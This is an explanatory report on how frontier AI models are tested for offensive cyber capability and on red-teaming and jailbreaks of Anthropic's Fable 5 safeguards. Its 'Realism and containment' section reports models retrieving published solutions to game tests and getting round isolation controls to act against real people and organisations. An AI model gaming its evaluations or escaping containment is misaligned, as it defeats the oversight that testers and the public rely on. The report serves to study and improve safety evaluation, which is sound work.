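Government bodies keep some tests private, partly to avoid helping attackers, so independent researchers can't easily repeat them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of ranges that researchers can use instead, with a common method for running models through them. Its results broadly agree with AISI's. Current systems completed a substantial share of realistic attack tasks, including some that required gaining a foothold and spreading through an internal network, but they could not yet reliably carry out attacks from beginning to end.

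An attacker may not need a reliable model. If a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten and nobody notices the failures, the attacker can keep trying until one works. The same success rate is much less useful against a utility where staff respond to the first alarm. The ranges measure how often a model succeeds when failure has no consequences, so their results apply better to attacks where failures go unnoticed.

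### What a larger computing budget buys

A score also depends on how long testers let the model work. They usually set the limit in tokens, which are the pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. With more tokens, the model can check its work, abandon a bad idea and try another.

Until late 2025, the token limit in a test made little difference, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens only added cost. AISI and Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A developer that had stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability.

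The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is a little over four and a half doublings, so each doubling adds about five points. If the pattern continued, another five points would require 100 million tokens, and the five after that would require 200 million. There is no obvious budget at which testers can conclude that they have measured everything the model can do.

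A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed the corporate range with a limit below 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

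The token limit also affects the measured rate of progress. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit understates their abilities more. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when it measured horizons at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The 4.7-month doubling time came from tests at the lower limit.

A company or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford these attempts. A range attempt of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI put the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Zhang's hypothetical gang of five, with at least $50,000 to spend, could pay for nearly 600 attempts at $85 each. Those attempts might still fail, since none of these four models finished the corporate range in AISI's reported tests.

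Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If each attempt costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283. The cost per success is high when the token budget for each attempt is too small for the model to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. A developer can use the lowest cost per success to judge whether the attackers it has in mind could afford an attack.

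If a model's success rate is still rising when the testing budget runs out, the score is a lower bound. AISI therefore wants testers to publish the success rate at each budget, which would let readers distinguish a weak model from one that testers stopped too early. Budget doesn't explain every difference, though. Newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

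### Planning an attack on a plant

AISI's ranges mostly test whether a model can get through a network. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published research on the earlier stage, in which an attacker plans how to achieve a particular result at an industrial site. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of them, the model received information about possible targets and had to construct a complete attack plan for a set objective.

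Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also placed at the frontier of capability, succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model did better than those three, succeeding in 36.2% of attempts, while the strongest American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

Such a wide spread among advanced models is surprising, and the published figures don't explain it. Some models may be much worse at planning. Others may have refused part of the work, in which case the test measured their safeguards along with their ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't compare these scores with the same models' results on other tests, and a developer can't tell whether its own model was among the three that scored 90%.

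The models also only had to plan attacks, not carry them out, and an attack that looks sound on paper can fail because a password has changed or a valve is stuck. Frenos sells security to industrial operators, so it has an interest in alarming results, though it also has reason to know the subject. However, its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that a better harness could have raised the scores.

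The study is still useful because planning an attack requires knowledge of the plant. If a model can supply that knowledge from a description of the site, it removes one of the obstacles that used to protect plants from people who knew only about computers. Thomas also pointed out that once an attacker was inside an industrial network, AI could map it slowly and quietly because it doesn't tire or lose patience.

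### Trials with and without the model

Puzzles and ranges measure what a model does alone, but a person working with a model can get further. When Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck on office IT, which many human intruders know well. Someone with that skill could have done the IT part and handed the rest to the model. The test could not show whether the model would then have succeeded.

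An uplift trial directly measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model, and the other has only tools that were already available. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Testing on a cyber range gives only indirect evidence of it.

AISI has run such a trial in biology. People without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, some with advanced models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models (margin of uncertainty 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), that would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group, with a margin from about 41% to 66%.

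For the waterworks, researchers could recruit people with modest computing skills and ask them to stop a simulated pump, some with the model and some without it. They could record how many in each group succeed and how long each person takes. The trial would resemble the AI-assisted attacks in the August advisory. The comparison group would need access to older models and open-weight ones, since real attackers have those. Otherwise the trial would measure the benefit of AI in general rather than what this release adds.

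Trials with people are slow and expensive, however, and because people differ from one another far more than repeated runs of one model do, a trial needs many volunteers to detect a moderate effect. By the time it finishes, the developer may have a newer version of the model, as happened within weeks with Mythos Preview. Trials are therefore better suited to checking what the results of cheaper tests mean than to deciding on each release. If a trial showed that models with a certain score on a range help people a great deal, the developer could treat that score as a warning sign in later models.

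### From scores to thresholds

Developers need a rule for turning test results into decisions, and OpenAI uses the fixed levels in its Preparedness Framework. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

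No single score determines whether a model has reached that threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra, based on test results and expert assessments. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

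Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two unknown flaws. Specialists also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and turned them into working attacks.

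OpenAI has retired the older hacking puzzles it used to identify models at the level below Critical, because recent models solve nearly all of them. Developers therefore have to replace their tests as models improve, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

Anthropic's published assessments rely more on comparisons between models. When it released Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model far less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were somewhat more capable than Sonnet 5. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five of its own tests and range testing by AISI. In these tests, the model ranked above Opus 4.8 but below Mythos 5. Opus 5 had improved at finding software flaws but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic gave it nearly the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

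Comparing a new model with an earlier one is practical because the company has already seen how the earlier model behaved in public. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to look at the risk a new model adds. But it relies on the earlier judgements being right. If the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were too weak, a model that matches it will have weak safeguards too. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but is hard to set.

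OpenAI's Critical threshold may be too high on its own for infrastructure. Both routes to the Critical level involve well-protected targets, but the attackers in the August advisory were looking for controllers with old software or weak passwords. A model could fall well short of Critical and still give real help to someone attacking the small waterworks. A developer worried about utilities would also need a lower threshold for targets with hardly any defences.

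The choice of test targets also limits what the results show. ExploitBench and OpenAI's expert assessments used browser software and an operating system. Anthropic lists ExploitBench and a test on the Firefox browser among those it ran on Claude Mythos 5.1. Skill at attacking a browser probably carries over to the computers in the utility's office, which run the same kind of software. It is weaker evidence of an ability to attack a controller that has operated the same valve for 15 years, because breaking in may be easier than knowing what to do next.

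<!-- Note for the editor: the seven-model study (S4) is left out. The research tool marked its paper "not to be used", and the researcher left it to you whether the page may stand. The step count for Cooling Tower comes from your outline. No source page was available for Google's threshold, Anthropic's formal threshold, or the Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 system cards, so the section does not cover them. -->

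## Why can a test miss what a model does in the world?

A developer can run a test correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because attackers won't use the model under test conditions. The test may understate the danger if attackers have better software than the testers had, and overstate it if the real target has alarms and staff that the test lacked.

### The software around the model

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the American defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, compares 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. The testers gave each model control of an attacking computer but no supporting software. Each model's score was the average of two marks, one for finding flaws in software and one for how far it got through an intrusion into a company network. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Booz Allen then connected Claude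 Sonnet to an attack harness, which supplied tools, memory and feedback, and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as the harness closing a 67-point gap. That figure is too exact, because Booz Allen published no score for the run with the harness. Without the harness, Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for intrusion, while Mythos scored 74 and 86. If the harness had raised only Sonnet 5's intrusion score, to Mythos's 86, Sonnet 5 would have scored 43 overall. That would have put it fourth, well below Mythos's overall score of 80.

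Booz Allen (2026) announced the study in the same press release as Guile, a product for disrupting AI attackers, so it had a commercial reason to stress the threat. But other evidence suggests the harness matters. AISI says the simple harness in its own tests lowers models' success rates. Anthropic's *Attack navigator*, which draws on real misuse, found that the most dangerous users currently stand out by the techniques they request. Anthropic expects that to change as those techniques become common, and thinks the software attackers build around a model will become the better warning sign.

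Testing models with almost no harness is a fair way to compare them, but it understates what an attacker could do with them. If a developer's specialists spend weeks building an excellent harness, however, the result may overstate what an ordinary criminal could achieve, at least until somebody shares an equally good one.

Attackers can also combine models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on progress another model had already made, which saved time and money. An attacker might use a cheap model for the routine steps and pay for the developer's new model only when the cheap one fails. A developer that tests its model by itself, from the beginning of an attack, could miss this use.

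### Changes after the test

The model may change between the test and the release. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview completed an industrial range that the earlier version had failed. After release, customers connect the model to tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. They may also deliberately alter the model.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could gain from such alterations on a small budget. They took an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and allowed themselves the equivalent of eight hours on one specialised AI processor. They gave the model no worked solutions and no help from a stronger model. Within those limits, they tried five kinds of change:

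- letting the model attempt a task several times
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after a failure
- training it on its own successful attempts
- having it redesign the way its harness organises the work

This budget was enough to raise the model's score on puzzles from a competition for high-school students by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because attackers can usually tell when they have got into a system, and can keep whichever version of the model worked.

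The benefit of repeated attempts depends on the target. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works. This calculation applies when an attacker can return to the same starting point, for example by studying a copy of a program on their own computer, but not to a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. For targets like the login page, Wei and colleagues assume a single attempt, so the attacker has to make any improvements beforehand.

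The experiment shows that a test of the unmodified model understates what a determined user could get from it. A developer can't estimate the difference by adding 40% to a current model's score, because the experiment used an older, smaller model on fairly easy puzzles, and a model that already solves nearly everything has little room to improve. The developer could instead make some of the same changes itself and report how much the score rises.

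An old test result can also overstate the danger. Operators repair the weaknesses the testers had in mind, and other models catch up, which reduces what the tested model adds. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded its index to 30 models and placed three at the level that only Mythos had reached in the original study. The highest mark for carrying out an intrusion with a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70. The model that scored 70, GLM-5.3-Flash, runs on users' own computers, where no provider can monitor it. An unchanged hosted model with a similar mark would therefore give attackers less uplift now than it would have in September.

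### Defenders and real machinery

Most cyber ranges have no defenders, so a model can succeed there even through activity that defenders might notice. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding AI defenders that repaired weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The AI attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% on undefended networks and from 0% to 55% on defended ones.

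Those two ranges cover different sets of networks, so comparisons on the same network are more informative. On two networks, one with 6 computers and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. In a more realistic exercise modelled on a company's network, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

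Detection alone didn't help much. In the company exercise, a smaller defending model detected the intruder ten times faster than the larger one, but it didn't change the passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security products or cyber ranges, and some of their defenders had advantages that few utilities could match. In one setup, a single defender had full control of every machine on the network. A range without defenders overstates the danger, though less so for a small waterworks with nobody watching for attacks. Testers could include defenders of different strengths, but RAND warns that this makes tests much more complex and expensive.

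Planted flaws can also make a test too easy. In Booz Allen's study, nearly every model did well at finding a flaw that testers had planted in a small program, but a genuine flaw in a large software library was far harder to find. Booz Allen's account of the second test is inconsistent. Booz Allen reports that all nine frontier models scored zero, but also that Anthropic's leading models spotted the flaw and Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. Either way, success with planted flaws greatly overstated most models' ability to find real ones.

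This gap may be closing for the newest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. With their safeguards off, both Astra models got through in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A developer can no longer assume that a model that does well on an easy range would fail against a better-protected network.

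A simulation can overstate the harm a model could do to physical equipment if it leaves out staff who would step in by hand. It can also understate the harm, because the real controller may be older and less secure than the simulated one, or a contractor may have left open a connection that is not on any diagram.

Testers can't attack a working water plant to find out what a model could do, because a mistake could cut off a town's water. Even if the utility agreed to the test, a hospital that relies on that water would not have agreed. Testers can instead buy the same controllers and run them in a laboratory, or build a copy of the plant's network. Those tests are worth doing, but testers still have to guess how the whole plant and its staff would react.

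### An authorised test on a copy of a real system

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* shows how much closer a test can get to real conditions when the system's owner cooperates. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several advanced models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The test took place on a staging copy, a separate version that engineers use to try out changes. It had the same defences as the platform in daily use but contained no real data, so the models couldn't disrupt anyone's work. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see.

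One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps. AISI's engineers hadn't known about this weakness and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in computing. A range can measure whether a model finds the weaknesses the range's designers thought of, but this trial showed that a model could also find one that competent people had left by accident.

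The trial also tested real alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the models did when working on their own. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. A test range with no penalty for setting off alarms would therefore have overstated the danger to this platform. Assuming that any alarm system would catch the model would have led a developer to underestimate the danger.

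The models also reported many problems that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. AISI got the most "high" and "critical" warnings when it had a model read the platform's source code, but experienced engineers had to work out which ones mattered. Some warnings described deliberate design choices, and others described risks the engineers had already dealt with elsewhere. A developer that counted those warnings without checking them would have overestimated the model's ability.

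The trial provides little evidence about attacks on pumps and valves, because AISI's platform has none. The trial also started after the attacker had got in. But a developer could run a similar trial with a few willing utilities, using a copy of the control network and spare equipment. The utilities would learn about their own weaknesses, and the developer would learn which obstacles stopped the model. Computing would probably be a small part of the cost. AISI spent less than £1,000 on it for the whole project, while its most experienced engineers were occupied with the checking.

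### Discoveries nobody listed

A developer that improves its harness and its ranges may still test only for attacks that somebody has thought of. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and lets computers check who they are communicating with.

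According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. Both companies are moving their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

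A list of harms organised by site would probably have missed this. It might include interference with pumps in one town and a locked billing system in another, but a weakness in widely used cryptography could affect many sectors at once. If the affected methods protect connections to old industrial equipment, utilities may need far longer than the two companies to replace them, because utilities keep control equipment in service for a long time.

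The discoveries weren't a complete surprise. The companies test cryptographic ability to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act. There had also been a public warning in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported improved attacks on HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. A careful developer could have expected later models to find a more serious weakness, though nobody could have said which one.

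Besides setting fixed tasks, a developer can learn from open-ended testing, which gives a model time to explore the technologies that many services share while specialists judge what it finds. If the model finds nothing, that is weak evidence of safety, because a longer search or a different question might have succeeded. Any test can therefore understate what the model could do, and nobody can estimate by how much.

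Withholding the model wouldn't remove the weaknesses. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests other laboratories with similar models could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. The test still gave the companies time to warn the government and strengthen their models' safeguards before attackers had the same help from a model.

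### Realism and containment

Models have sometimes gamed their tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, observed models retrieving published solutions in their experiments. In 2026, some tests also reached people and systems outside the test, and evaluators began to restrict internet access. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported such cases involving AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

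OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that its models got round the controls meant to isolate them, but AISI's testers had deliberately given their models internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, although its investigation found no resulting harm. AISI had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

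AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, with tighter internet controls and monitoring of each test as it runs. AISI staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

These precautions make the tests safer but can make them less realistic. A model with no internet access can't download a tool or look up the manual for an unfamiliar controller, so it may fail at something an attacker could do easily. Testers can put copies of tools and manuals inside the sealed network, but then they decide in advance what the model may need. The model can't use a source of help that nobody thought to include, which brings back the problem of the unlisted discovery.

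The conflict between making a test realistic and keeping it safe gets worse as models improve. Testing a weak model with open internet access is unlikely to do much damage, but it also reveals little that matters. A realistic test of a very capable model would teach the developer the most, but could also do the most harm to outsiders. The developer should start in a sealed network and add outside access only for a stated purpose, with somebody able to stop the run. It should then publish those restrictions with the score, so that readers don't mistake a failure caused by lack of access to a manual for a lack of ability.

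## What can attempts to break a model's safeguards establish?

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. A developer can still release a model with a worrying score if the safeguards reliably prevent people from using it to attack targets such as a waterworks. The developer therefore needs evidence that the safeguards hold against people who are trying to break them.

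Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how much can depend on a model's safeguards. Mythos 5, to which access is restricted, is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in a version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on sale.

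Fable 5's filters work in two stages. The first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to the second, a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on the filters working, because anyone who gets past them can use Fable 5, which succeeds in almost 90% of attempts, instead of Opus 4.8, which succeeds in about 9%.

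### What the safeguards had to withstand

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the safeguards as preventing "everyday coders" from using the model to hack infrastructure. Skilled, patient attackers are harder to stop, and Anthropic did not promise to stop them all. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic aimed to make these jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. To help with detection, the company began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

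Anthropic took a similar approach to chemical, biological and nuclear risks in 2025. Its standard required safeguards to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but the company did not aim to stop jailbreaks that worked only in narrow cases. A jailbreak's breadth matters because an attack on a utility takes many steps. An attacker can use a universal jailbreak for all of them, but may need a different narrow one for each.

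For Fable 5, Anthropic expected the filters to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". To test this, the red-teaming had to measure how long skilled people took to get dangerous help and how much they got.

Anthropic gave its testers tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If the testers failed, the safeguards were probably the reason, because the model could do the work. But completing such an easy task doesn't show whether the same jailbreak would also work on tasks that need the abilities that set Fable 5 apart from older models.

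### Which version each group attacked

The launch announcement said that an outside bug bounty, a competition with rewards for finding jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, although a reader of the announcement could easily assume they had attacked Fable 5.

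| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions; sometimes several steps of a longer task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
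| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simpler task |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one jailbreak; about five more seeking a universal one | One working Firefox attack and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
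| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute because the second-stage filter was the same and Anthropic trained the first stage on the same data. But the first stage reads a model's internal activity, which differs between models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two sets of defences weren't identical.

The 1,000 hours were spread over 100,000 attempts, an average of 36 seconds each. Participants used a set interface that ruled out highly automated attacks, so they had fewer options than a paying customer who writes programs that call the model. In the private bounty, Anthropic's identity checks and the short schedule limited the number of attempts.

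AISI's test is the most informative because its staff attacked the safeguards that customers would actually face. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably complete long tasks. They thought further changes to their method might succeed. AISI warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaks took, because its staff had to adapt their methods and had little time.

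The team that had made the most progress against the real safeguards was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It had therefore attacked the safeguards for less time than Anthropic expected them to hold.

AISI's progress and the unnamed partner's clean result are compatible because they tried different jailbreaks. The partner tried publicly available ones, which failed, while AISI's specialists built a new one and partly succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that the safeguards would stop a person of modest skill who copies methods from the internet to attack a waterworks, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a state-sponsored group with its own researchers.

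Summaries can lose these distinctions. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that the Firefox attack by the testing company Trajectory Labs involved an earlier version of the safeguards. Anthropic explains in the system card that the testers developed their approach on that version, then spent five days adapting it to the launch version.

### From launch to suspension

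Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

On Friday 12 June, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

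Most of what is public about the government's concern comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had written a report on a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned the flaws but not the code. The order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

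On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

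### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same work and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

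This is a good argument about the results in Amazon's report, because withholding Fable 5 hardly hinders an attacker if a free or cheap alternative does the same work.

The argument is weaker when applied to the method, because the report shows only what Amazon's researchers obtained with it, and others might have obtained more. Even if the same results are available elsewhere, the company still needs to know whether the method gives access to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it doesn't, and that it reached only routine defensive work that the filters block as a precaution. Nobody has published a test in which people used the method to try for something only Fable 5 could do, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement and on CAISI's view of the safeguards as a whole.

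The government may have had a reason it couldn't publish, or it may have treated any bypass of such a capable model as unacceptable until someone had examined it. The second position is understandable for a few days, because officials can't know at first how broad a bypass is, but it doesn't work as a permanent standard. Every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and Anthropic was probably right that recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

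Amazon's finding was consistent with the tests before launch, in which testers had already found narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic had warned that there would be more. The tests gave a fair idea of the kind of weakness that would turn up, but they didn't prepare Anthropic and the government to agree on how much such a weakness mattered.

### The safety margin

According to Anthropic, Amazon's method reached only borderline requests because Fable 5 has a wide safety margin. The width of that margin depends on how suspicious a request must look before the filters block it.

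Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests about computer security are harmful. On a lenient setting, a filter might block 90 of the harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. On a strict setting, it might block 99 of the harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. The strict setting would block nine more harmful requests and 1,700 more harmless ones, or about 190 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

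The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. If a user gets a request just past a strict filter, the result is likely to be harmless, because the dangerous requests are well inside the range the filter blocks. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets through the margin and produces one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one produces a whole class of them. The company classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

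This protection hinders defenders. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to write secure code triggered the filters, as SC Media reported. Anthropic said the filters trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who use the model for essays and spreadsheets, so people who work in security must trigger them far more often.

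Opus 4.8 answers most blocked requests, so a waterworks engineer who wants to check the utility's own systems still gets some help, but from a model that is much worse at the task. The engineer will probably accept that answer, while an attacker has a reason to keep looking for a way around the block. The margin therefore most reliably restricts people who aren't trying to evade it.

Repairing a safeguard can make it flag more harmless requests, as happened during ordinary programming with the filter that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report. By September, the company had reduced such errors for the next model, Fable 5.1, and had decided to let every user look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that the company still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run,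 because attackers more often work that way. A small utility usually has only the compiled software that came with its controllers, so allowing source code searches may help the manufacturer more than the utility.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common way to grade jailbreaks after the June dispute. Anthropic published an early version in July. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

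- capability gain, or the uplift it gives an attacker
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the method needs to produce a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the method

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example when the developer has no quick repair, but they can't lower it.

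Capability gain, like Anthropic's line between high-risk and low-risk requests, shifts as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

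On this scale, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. With the scale, the company and the government could have argued in June about the narrower question of whether the method could produce anything those models couldn't.

A moving baseline is useful for deciding how urgently to repair one model, but it is a poor measure of how safe the waterworks is. If an open-weight model becomes able to do what only Fable 5 could do before, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a lower score, even though more attackers now have the ability and the danger may have grown.

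The four criteria also leave out the target of the attack. A method that works against a single flaw scores zero for breadth, even if thousands of utilities run equipment with that flaw. Assessors could correct for this by raising the level, but Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A criterion for likely damage, applied before the harm starts, would serve infrastructure operators better.

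Scores can change for other reasons too. A method that was difficult to find scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score if somebody posts it online the next day.

### Fixed hours against many attackers

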